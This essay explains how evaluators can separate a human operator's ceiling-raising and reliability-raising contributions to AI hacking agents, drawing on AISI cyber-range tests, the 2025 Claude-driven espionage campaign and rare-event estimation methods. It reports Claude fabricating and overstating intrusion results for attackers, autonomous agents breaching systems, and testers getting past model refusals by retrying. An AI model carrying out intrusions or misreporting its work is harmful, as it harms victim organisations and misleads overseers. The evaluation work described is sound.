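# Ceiling-raising and reliability-raising contributions of human operators to AI-driven intrusions

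## Agents, operators and why an average success rate is not enough

A hacking agent is an AI system that plans and carries out the steps of an intrusion into a computer system, using software tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Its main component is a large language model that runs in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and then choosing the next command. Some agents work without human help. Others have an operator, a person who directs the agent, corrects it or supplies something it lacks while it works.

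A human operator can help an AI agent break into more test systems in two ways. A ceiling-raising contribution opens systems that the agent never compromises alone, while a reliability-raising contribution makes the agent succeed more often on systems it already compromises some of the time. The distinction matters for judging risk because an attacker without a skilled operator can often make up for poor reliability by running the agent again, but rerunning it won't open systems that are beyond its ability. Testers often publish an average success rate, which doesn't distinguish between the two contributions because both can produce the same average.

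### Targets, attempts and budgets

A target is one test system or challenge with a checkable success condition. An attempt is one run against one target, from a fresh start until the agent succeeds or exhausts its budget. The budget limits money, time, turns or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). Because every attempt starts fresh, the agent learns nothing from earlier failures, so its chance of success on each attempt can be treated as fixed. This chance is the per-attempt success rate, written p when the agent works alone and q when an operator may step in.

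Testers mostly use two settings. The first is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The tester only has to check whether the flag is right. These challenges test specific skills in isolation. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on 70 narrow tasks, graded from beginner to expert level. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

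The other setting is the cyber range, a simulated network where the agent must chain many steps together and move between machines. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, at a cost of about $85 per attempt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Paying an operator to watch even part of each attempt would probably cost much more. This range is easier than many real networks because no defenders respond and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

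In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. That puts its p for this target at about 0.3. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, got through 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. The results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) were starker. Those two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every run they completed and without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. (AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not carry over to the public versions.)

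Both a success rate and the value an operator adds therefore depend on the agent and the target. An operator able to steer GPT-5.6 Sol through Zero Energy would have helped it solve a target it never solved in testing. The same operator could not improve GPT-6 Astra's observed success rate on that target, which is already 100%.

An average success rate over many targets doesn't show how success is distributed among them. On expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs. The model might solve about three quarters of the challenges every time and the rest never, or it might have roughly a three-in-four chance on each. In the first case, an operator could raise the score only by helping the model solve challenges it never solves alone. In the second, the model already solves every challenge some of the time, so an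 operator could only improve its reliability.

### Comparing the agent with and without a person

Researchers call a related kind of experiment an "uplift study". They typically assign people at random to work with or without access to an AI system, and measure how much difference the access makes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists several conflicting uses of "uplift". For example, the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance, while OpenAI has used the word for changes in performance from one model version to the next.

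To measure an operator's contribution, a study compares an agent-alone condition, in which no one intervenes after the attempt starts, with an assisted condition, in which an operator may. Uplift studies instead compare a person's results with and without AI. Because the two kinds of study use different baselines, their results can differ widely. For example, a complete beginner who can do nothing alone might show enormous uplift from a very strong agent and still contribute nothing to the agent's results.

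For a fair comparison, the two conditions need the same agent, the same targets and the same budget. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* counts a model update halfway through among the threats to such trials. An update could change p itself, and a careless tester would credit the operator with the difference. The phrase "after the attempt starts" excludes earlier work, such as building software around the model or writing its instructions. That work is present in both conditions and counts as part of the agent.

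### The 2025 espionage campaign

Real attackers already divide the work between people and agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own and that the human operators supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort.

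The operators chose the targets and then stepped in at only "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, according to a shorter public summary from Anthropic. They approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In another, the theft of a database, Claude spent two to six hours and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

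Anthropic inferred the division of labour from the tempo, volume and pattern of activity. It could see only the use of Claude, so its estimate may miss work that the operators did elsewhere. The day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

Outside experts had broader doubts. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that attackers leave in systems. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt". Experts quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also questioned how autonomous the operation had been. Agents' actions since then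 make a high degree of autonomy easier to believe, but they do not confirm the 80 to 90% figure for this campaign.

Even an exact figure for how the work was divided would not show how many of the intrusions would have failed without the operators. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything. These checks may have rescued attempts that would otherwise have failed some of the time, in which case the operators raised reliability. At one or two organisations, the agent might never have got in without a correction, in which case the operators raised the ceiling. The operators' approvals may also have been a formality that changed nothing. Anthropic's account is compatible with all of these possibilities.

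To choose between them, an investigator would need to know how well the same agent performs against the same organisations when no one steps in. An incident does not provide that comparison, because each victim faced only one arrangement of people and software, and nobody can rerun the attack on the network as it was at the time. Operators can also raise a campaign's success rate by picking weakly defended organisations, without changing the agent's chance against any one of them.

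The operators' most important work may fall outside this comparison. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. They found that the espionage group had used 30 catalogued attack techniques, but dozens of medium-risk actors had used a similar number. The group stood out for its scaffolding, the software it had built around Claude so that the agent could chain the stages of an attack together. Under the definitions used here, scaffolding in place before an attempt began is part of the agent, however much human skill went into it.

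Later incident reports leave the same gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the 2025 way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One politically motivated hacker tracked 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 of them. That is a success rate of at least a third for the person and the agent together, and there is no way to separate out the person's contribution.

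Anthropic also noted that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. People may give more attention to the victims that matter most to them, so this does not establish that operators can compromise targets that agents cannot.

Some recent intrusions had no operator. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, linked the breach to security testing at OpenAI. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in November. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Google's analysts had found what they believe is the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage.

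If an agent has compromised a target unaided, an operator could at most have made its success there more reliable, because the agent was already able to succeed alone. When an operator was present, a successful intrusion does not show whether the agent needed one.

### Ten targets and two operators

Controlled tests can have problems too, even though they include an agent-alone condition, as this invented example shows. Suppose a tester knows the exact per-attempt success rate on each of ten targets, both for the agent alone and for the agent with each of two operators.

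| Target | Agent alone (p) | With Operator A (q) | With Operator B (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Mean** | **0.34** | **0.54** | **0.54** |

Alone, the agent has some chance against the first seven targets and none against the last three. Its mean success rate is 0.34, so it will compromise 3.4 targets on average if it attempts each one once.

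Operator A improves the agent's chances on each of the first seven targets, most of all on targets 4 and 5, but not on the last three. Operator B makes no difference on the first seven but gives the agent a good chance against each of the last three. Operator A's improvements (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3) add up to 2.0, and so do Operator B's (0.8, 0.7 and 0.5). Over ten targets, each operator therefore raises the agent's mean success rate by 0.20, from 0.34 to 0.54, so a tester who reports only this increase could be describing either operator.

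Which operator assists the agent matters a great deal to the owners of the ten systems. Operator A does not change the agent's success rate against target 8, but with Operator B the agent gets in four times out of five. Against target 4, Operator A raises the agent's success rate from 0.5 to 0.9, while Operator B has no effect. An attacker with money for many attempts but no skilled helper could get much of Operator A's effect by running the agent repeatedly, but none of Operator B's.

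Real operators probably raise both the agent's ceiling and its reliability, and testers don't know the exact success rates. With only five or ten attempts per target, target 7, which the agent compromises one time in ten, can easily look the same as target 8, which it never compromises.

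## The two contributions defined, and five kinds of help that test the definition

An operator's average gain is the agent's mean success rate with the operator minus its mean success rate alone. Every target has either p = 0 or p above 0, so a tester can add up the gain in each group separately. For N targets:

- Ceiling-raising contribution = (sum of q over the targets with p = 0) / N
- Reliability-raising contribution = (sum of q − p over the targets with p above 0) / N

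The two contributions sum to the operator's average gain, because q − p equals q when p is 0. This identity holds for any agent, operator and set of targets, however the operator helps.

In the ten-target example, Operator A's ceiling-raising contribution is 0 and their reliability-raising contribution is 2.0 / 10 = 0.20. Operator B's contributions are 0.20 and 0, respectively.

The ceiling-raising contribution can't be negative, because a success rate can't fall below zero, but the reliability-raising contribution can, since an operator may interrupt an agent that was doing well or talk it into a bad plan. Some evidence for this comes from outside hacking. *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (2025) compared automated, human-guided and mixed versions of a system that builds software tools, and warned that mistaken human feedback early on could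 lead to more and more errors.

Suppose Operator C gets the agent into targets 8 and 9 half the time, but lowers its success rate by 0.2 on each of targets 1 to 5. The ceiling-raising contribution is 0.10, the reliability-raising contribution is −0.10, and the mean success rate stays at 0.34. A tester who looked only at the mean would conclude that Operator C made no difference, even though the agent can now get into two systems that it couldn't before.

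Both figures also depend on which targets the tester includes. Adding ten targets that nobody can compromise would halve both contributions. A tester's choice of targets can also rule out one of the contributions in advance. *Instruction Agent* (2025) gave an agent plans drawn from human demonstrations of ordinary computer tasks. The researchers took the 130 tasks in a 369-task benchmark that three leading agents had all failed, and sampled 20 of them, reasoning that tasks other agents had already solved would not be a meaningful test. If p was 0 on all 20, the test could measure only ceiling-raising help, however much the demonstrations might have improved reliability on the 239 excluded tasks. But failure by three other agents doesn't guarantee that this agent would have failed without a demonstration, so some of the gain may have been in reliability.

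### Both patterns in tests of a newer model

The same arithmetic applies to any change to an agent. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show both patterns, caused by a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) rather than by an operator.

The earlier checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment). According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

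Here p is the earlier checkpoint's success rate and q is the newer one's. The mean over the two ranges rose from 0.15 to 0.45. Half of that 0.30 gain is reliability-raising, from The Last Ones, and half is ceiling-raising, from Cooling Tower. This split takes the observed rates at face value, including p = 0 for Cooling Tower, and how many failures would justify treating p as zero is a separate question. The improvement on The Last Ones is also uncertain, because two equally good checkpoints would show a gap that large in the newer one's favour more than one time in ten by chance.

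The obstacle that keeps p at zero may have little to do with what makes a target special. On Cooling Tower, AISI found that the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. An operator who knew nothing about industrial equipment might have got it past that point, although it could still have failed later.

By August 2026, four publicly released models with private weights had solved The Last Ones, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The best two solved it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved it in 1 of 10. Help on The Last Ones would therefore be reliability-raising for any of these five models, but ceiling-raising for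 Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished it in AISI's tests.

On the harder range, Zero Energy, the whole gain from a newer model is ceiling-raising. The observed success rate is 0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

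The split also depends on what the tester counts as success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones and scores an agent's progress by the milestones it reaches. Suppose an agent working alone never gets past the fourth milestone, but reaches the sixth with an operator's help. The operator has raised the ceiling on two targets if each milestone counts as a target, but has contributed nothing if only the full takeover counts. A tester should therefore choose the success condition before seeing any results.

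### Restarting failed attempts

The identity divides up the operator's gain but doesn't explain it. Five imagined operators, each giving only one kind of help, show where that is a problem. In each case the tester can add a control, an extra condition that checks whether the result depended on the operator. The tester can restart the agent automatically, give it an equal extra budget, supply a missing resource without the person, or have the person work without the agent.

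The first kind of help comes from an operator who only restarts the agent when it fails. On a target with p = 0.3, three attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. On a target with p = 0, restarting achieves nothing, so it cannot raise the ceiling. In the ten-target example, allowing three attempts at every target gives an average success rate of 0.52, close to the 0.54 the agent reaches in single attempts with Operator A.

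It is debatable whether this operator contributes anything. Each restart begins a new attempt, so the chance of success per attempt stays at 0.3, q equals p, and the contribution is zero. But a tester who counts the operator's whole session as one assisted attempt will record q = 0.66 and credit the operator with a gain of 0.36.

The control is a script that restarts the agent as many times as the operator did. Running it need not be expensive. AISI put the cost of a full attempt on one of its ranges at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

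A script can't always replace the person, though, because someone has to notice that an attempt has failed. That is easy when the tester can check a flag. But in the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work, and a script that trusted those reports would have stopped too early. An operator may also abandon a hopeless attempt halfway through, which saves money for another, so the tester should give the script the same total budget as the operator, not just the same number of restarts.

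### Choosing among the agent's proposals

Another operator contributes no ideas and only picks from the steps that the agent suggests. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag team that worked this way. The team used a standard prompt to have a model read a challenge's code and list the likely weaknesses. The model returned several possible routes with a brief reason for each, and a person chose which to follow.

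Picking the right step from the agent's list is usually reliability-raising help, because the agent has already thought of that step. The definition is harder to apply to long chains of decisions. Suppose the agent always lists the right step but chooses it only half the time, and a single wrong choice ruins the attempt. Over ten choices, its success rate without help, p, is 1 in 1,024. An operator who always recognises the right step raises that rate to 1.

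Because p is above zero, the whole gain counts as reliability-raising. Yet an attacker without the operator would need 1,024 attempts on average, which at $85 each would cost about $87,000. With twenty choices the cost would be about $89 million. For most attackers that might as well be impossible, and a tester who made ten attempts would almost certainly see ten failures and record the target as one the agent never compromises. (Real agents can often recover from a wrong choice, so the true figures would be less extreme.)

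Conversely, an agent might list the right step every time but always choose another. Then p is 0 and the operator raises the ceiling, even though the agent came up with every idea.

The useful control here is to give the agent enough extra budget to try each of its own proposals in turn. If it then succeeds, the operator's judgement substituted for computing power that the attacker could have bought. If it still fails, the operator supplied something the extra budget could not.

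A model's chance of success can depend heavily on its token budget. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow tasks every time. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. On the ranges, AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. A target can therefore have p = 0 at one budget and p above 0 at a larger one, so the same help from an operator can raise the ceiling at the smaller budget and reliability at the larger one. A claim that an operator raised the ceiling means little unless the tester states the budget.

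### Ending a repeated mistake

Agents sometimes get stuck repeating an action that has already failed, and a short hint can get them moving again. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live contest in which a person steered an agent out of a cycle of running and fixing code.

The same hint can make either contribution. If the agent escapes from the loop by itself in one attempt out of five and then goes on to succeed, the hint improves its reliability. If it never escapes by itself, the hint raises the ceiling. The amount of work the operator does is not a reliable sign of which contribution they made, because a five-word hint may put a new target within the agent's reach, while hours of careful steering may only make a likely success more likely.

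A hint's content is harder to account for. "Try a different approach" reveals nothing about the target, whereas naming the faulty component reveals part of the solution. If each hint raises the success rate from 0 to 0.5, the identity gives them the same ceiling-raising contribution, although the agent needed far less help in the first case.

AISI faced a similar ambiguity in runs with no operator. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record of such runs whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep planning over a long task. A hint with no information about the target would be a good test, because an agent that got past the obstacle with only that hint probably had the necessary skill already.

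The tester can restart the agent automatically to see whether the loop came from an unlucky early choice that a new attempt would avoid, and can give it a larger budget to see whether it would eventually have escaped the loop on its own. If neither works, the tester can have software send the same general hint at fixed intervals, with nobody watching. An agent that then succeeds needed the hint but not a person's judgement about when to give it.

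A developer who learns this will probably build the hint into the agent's software. The hint is then part of the agent, so p rises above zero and an operator who later gives the same advice can no longer raise the ceiling on that target.

### Supplying access, tools or a working environment

An operator may also provide something the agent can't get by itself, such as a password, a program or a working internet connection. If the agent always fails without it, the operator's contribution is ceiling-raising by definition. But the improvement may come entirely from the resource and not from anything else the operator did. To check, the tester can supply the resource before the attempt starts and let the agent work alone. If the agent then succeeds as often as it did with the operator's help, the operator contributed nothing beyond supplying the resource.

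*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar test by the consulting firm Booz Allen. The firm set 18 models against a live corporate network with no supporting software and nobody steering, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. Booz Allen then gave the 15th-place model an attack harness, which is software that surrounds a model and supports its work, and the model matched the leader. If an operator had installed that harness partway through an attempt, a tester without this control could have credited the operator with a gain that the software produces alone.

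Access can also come from an accident. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router in the Zero Energy tests gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. A person who had arranged the same shortcut would have looked like a helpful operator. Since every successful run may have benefited from the misconfiguration, the models' perfect record doesn't show how often they would succeed on the range as designed.

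Some tests give the attacker resources from the start. UK AISI and CAISI point out that The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, so every success rate on that range, including Mythos Preview's 6 out of 10, excludes the work of getting in. In a real attack, an operator might do that work. If the agent could not, the operator would be raising the ceiling in a way that this range can't measure.

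Sometimes an agent lacks a resource only because of a fault in the test environment. In the competition with the looping agent, the person also supplied a file that a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading. If a real attacker's agent could have downloaded the file, p = 0 reflects the test environment rather than the agent. Evaluators should fix the fault and measure p again before crediting anyone with raising the ceiling.

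Stronger agents may need less of this help. Zorz reported that the models that solved Zero Energy built or repaired their own tools as they went. An operator who supplied a ready-made tool could at most have saved them time.

### Doing the decisive step

The last operator solves the hardest part and leaves the routine work to the agent. If the agent never succeeds alone and the pair succeeds 60% of the time, the operator's ceiling-raising contribution on that target is 0.6. That figure is correct, but it may be misleading about the agent's role.

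The identity omits how often the person would succeed without the agent. If that rate is also 60%, the person broke in and the agent made no difference to the outcome. If it is zero, neither could have succeeded alone. If it is 20%, the person could sometimes succeed alone but did much better with the agent. The identity gives the same answer in all three cases because p is 0 and q is 0.6. Distinguishing them requires a condition in which the person works without the agent.

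The tester has to decide how much time to allow the person in that condition. The Last Ones takes about 20 hours of expert work, so an expert with one hour would almost certainly fail alone. But the expert might use that hour to get an agent past the one step that was blocking it, and leave the other 31 steps to the agent. With 20 hours, the same expert might not need the agent at all. The agent would therefore look essential in a one-hour comparison, but might look like a convenience in a 20-hour one. Both results could be correct, but the first applies to attackers who are short of expert time and the second to those who have plenty.

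Existing studies tend to cover only part of this comparison. Uplift studies, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists among the ways to test for dangerous capabilities, can show what the person does alone, but not what the agent does alone. AISI's Zero Energy tests measured the agents alone. AISI said that a human steering the agent could improve the results, but Zorz noted that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. To know what an operator who performs the decisive step adds, researchers would have to test the agent alone, the person alone and the two together on the same targets.

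## When an agent can be said never to compromise a target

The split between the two contributions depends on which targets have p = 0, but a tester cannot establish that p is zero from a finite number of failures, because an agent with a small chance of success can produce the same record. The tester can use the failures to set a limit on how large p is likely to be.

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester can look for the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

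(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the one-sided 95% upper bound on p. If p were any larger, the chance that every attempt would fail would be below 5%.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |

If an agent fails all n attempts on a target, the upper bound on its success rate is close to 3/n once n reaches about 30. Three failures rule out very little, since an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. After ten failures, the success rate could still be one in four. In the ten-target example, the agent compromises target 7 in 10% of attempts, so ten attempts on it would all fail about 35% of the time.

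This uncertainty also affects estimates of the operator's contribution. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts alone on a range such as Cooling Tower, then succeeds in five of ten with an operator. The observed rates suggest a ceiling-raising contribution of 0.5 on that target. But p, the agent's chance of succeeding alone, might be 0.2, in which case the operator added about 0.3, all of it in reliability.

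Pooling results from several targets can give a tighter bound on an agent's average success rate than results from one target give on its rate there. If an agent fails ten times on each of ten targets, the hundred failures limit its average success rate over the ten to about 0.03, although its rate on any single target could still be much higher. The tester has to choose the ten targets in advance, because testing fifty and then pooling the ten without a success would select for the agent's bad luck as well as the targets' difficulty.

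The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. If one faulty firewall rule made all ten fail, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### Three reasons for a record of failures

An agent may fail every time because the tester made too few attempts, in which case p is already above zero and more attempts will eventually produce a success. It may also fail because each attempt had too small a budget. Repeating the same short attempt may then never work, and the tester has to allow longer ones. If success requires something the agent cannot obtain, such as a password it has no way of getting or a skill it lacks, neither more attempts nor longer ones will help.

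Results on the range The Last Ones show why testers should distinguish too few attempts from too small a token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished that range with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who made 1,000 attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore probably record 1,000 failures and an upper bound of 0.003 on the success rate. That bound would be correct for attempts of that length, but Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI allowed 100 million tokens.

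It is harder to show that an agent lacks something it cannot obtain. One sign is that its progress stops while it still has budget left. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones within the 100 million tokens allowed, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The paper also warns that turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long histories can cause the same plateau. The control described earlier, in which the missing resource is supplied in advance, is a more direct test.

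### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025, testers had some reason to think small token budgets were enough. Many models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true of the newest models.

AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested models released in or before November 2025 on part of their private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also gave the agents a tool that compressed their earlier history, so they could keep working after filling the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Irregular did something similar.

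A larger token budget helped both older and newer models, but it helped the newer ones more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded zeros on those tasks. If an operator had then helped the agent solve them, the tester might have wrongly concluded that the operator raised the agent's ceiling. Attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so stopping early would have saved little per attempt.

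AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This is encouraging for an attacker with money to spend, but each further gain of the same size costs twice as much as the last. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the surrounding software, and its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

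*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a later AISI paper, covers more models. It uses results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the limit, which the paper defines as gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model with no successes at 50 million tokens might therefore also succeed with a larger budget.

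Long tasks are the most likely to show a false zero. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from the AI evaluator METR. A task that takes a person a minute took an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long one would take billions. Results varied widely around this trend, but a fixed token budget will still tend to cut off the longest tasks first, which are also where an operator has the most chances to step in.

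AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens, had an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that would take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, the task length rose to about 4 hours. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for some comparisons because success rates without it are too high to calculate these lengths, but it acknowledges that the limit artificially lowers the scores.

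Testers can use one set of runs to measure success at many budgets. They can run each attempt once at the highest budget, note how much it had used when it succeeded, and count it as a failure at any budget below that amount. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied this method to finished runs on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. Success rose with budget, but very unevenly. One weakness of the method is that an agent might plan differently if it knew from the start that its budget was small.

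A tester with a fixed budget also has to choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four sets of open-ended problems. Extra tokens kept improving the results, but beyond a certain point, starting afresh improved them more than continuing the same session. The best length for an attempt therefore depends on the agent and the task, and a tester who tries only one length may see no successes when another length would have produced one.

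### Estimating a success rate without seeing a success

Some success rates are too low to measure directly. To show that a success rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need almost 3,000 straight failures. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways of estimating such rates from partial successes. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests both methods.

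The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in a fixed order. The tester starts the agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, using either a solution written by a person or a saved run in which an agent got that far. Multiplying the success rates at the steps gives an estimate of p.

Suppose a target has three steps and the tester makes 20 attempts at each. The agent completes the first step 10 times, the second 4 times and the third 2 times. The estimate of p, the probability that the agent completes the whole task, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. If p is 0.01, the chance that 60 attempts at the whole task would all fail is more than half, and the tester would learn little from them.

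If the agent never completes one of the steps, the product is zero and the method hasn't helped the tester. In the second method, expert best-of-N, the agent produces N possible next actions at every turn, and software ranks them by how likely the model was to produce each one. A human expert then picks the highest-ranked one that seems to make progress.

The method counts this help against the agent in bits, a unit of information. Picking one of N equally likely options counts as log2(N) bits, or 4 bits if there are 16 options. In expert best-of-N, the count depends on rank instead, and choosing the proposal in position i counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits. The top proposal counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the third as about 3.6. The estimate of p is 2 to the power of minus the total number of bits.

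Suppose that, on the same three-step target, the expert picks the top-ranked proposal, then a second-ranked one, then a third-ranked one. These choices total about 7.2 bits, and the estimate of p is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/12 = 1/144, or about 0.007. The expert does the same job as an operator who only chooses among the agent's proposals. If the estimate were reliable, a tester could use it to tell whether such an operator had put a new target within the agent's reach or had made a rare success more common.

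It is not reliable. Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten short tasks, such as debugging a program or working through a chain of puzzles, with the older models GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. None of the tasks involved hacking. They measured the real success rates with 100 full attempts per task and made another 100 attempts at each milestone.

When success required passing every milestone in order, nine of the ten real success rates fell within the milestone method's 97.5% intervals. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten fell outside, and the method consistently underestimated success because the agents reached correct answers by routes that the milestones left out. A hacking agent may also find a way in that the tester did not foresee.

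Expert best-of-N did much worse. On a task about quantities of freon, the agent gave the right final answer 91% of the time, while the milestone estimate was 56% and the expert estimate was 0.2%. The main fault is that every choice counts as at least 1 bit, even if almost any proposal would have worked, so each choice at least halves the estimate. The easiest task had eight steps, most of which only required doubling a number. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight top-ranked choices would give.

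The test had only three expert-guided runs per task, and most of the real success rates were far above the tiny ones the methods were meant for. It doesn't show how large the errors would be at one in a million. But underestimating p makes a target look further out of reach than it is, and so makes an operator's help look more like ceiling-raising than it should.

### What has followed those methods

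Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing from the statistics of rare events, and in 2026 several groups did this for language models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted one of the techniques that Højmark's group had suggested. The method generates many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy those that seem most likely to end in the rare event and drop some of the others. Each response has a weight that corrects for the copying, so the estimate is right on average.

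In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000, a rate estimated from roughly a million ordinary samples. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the method gave an average estimate over 40 runs that was within about 1% of that rate. Estimates from single runs varied by more than the rate itself, so one run would be unreliable. To use the method on a hacking agent, a tester would have to copy the state of the whole network at every pause.

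Another approach is importance sampling, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies to language models. The tester samples from a source that produces the rare event more often, then reweights the results to match the original model. Expert best-of-N is a version of this with the wrong weights. Importance sampling can also fail if the substitute source seldom produces some of the original model's successes, as could happen with an expert who always favoured one way into a system.

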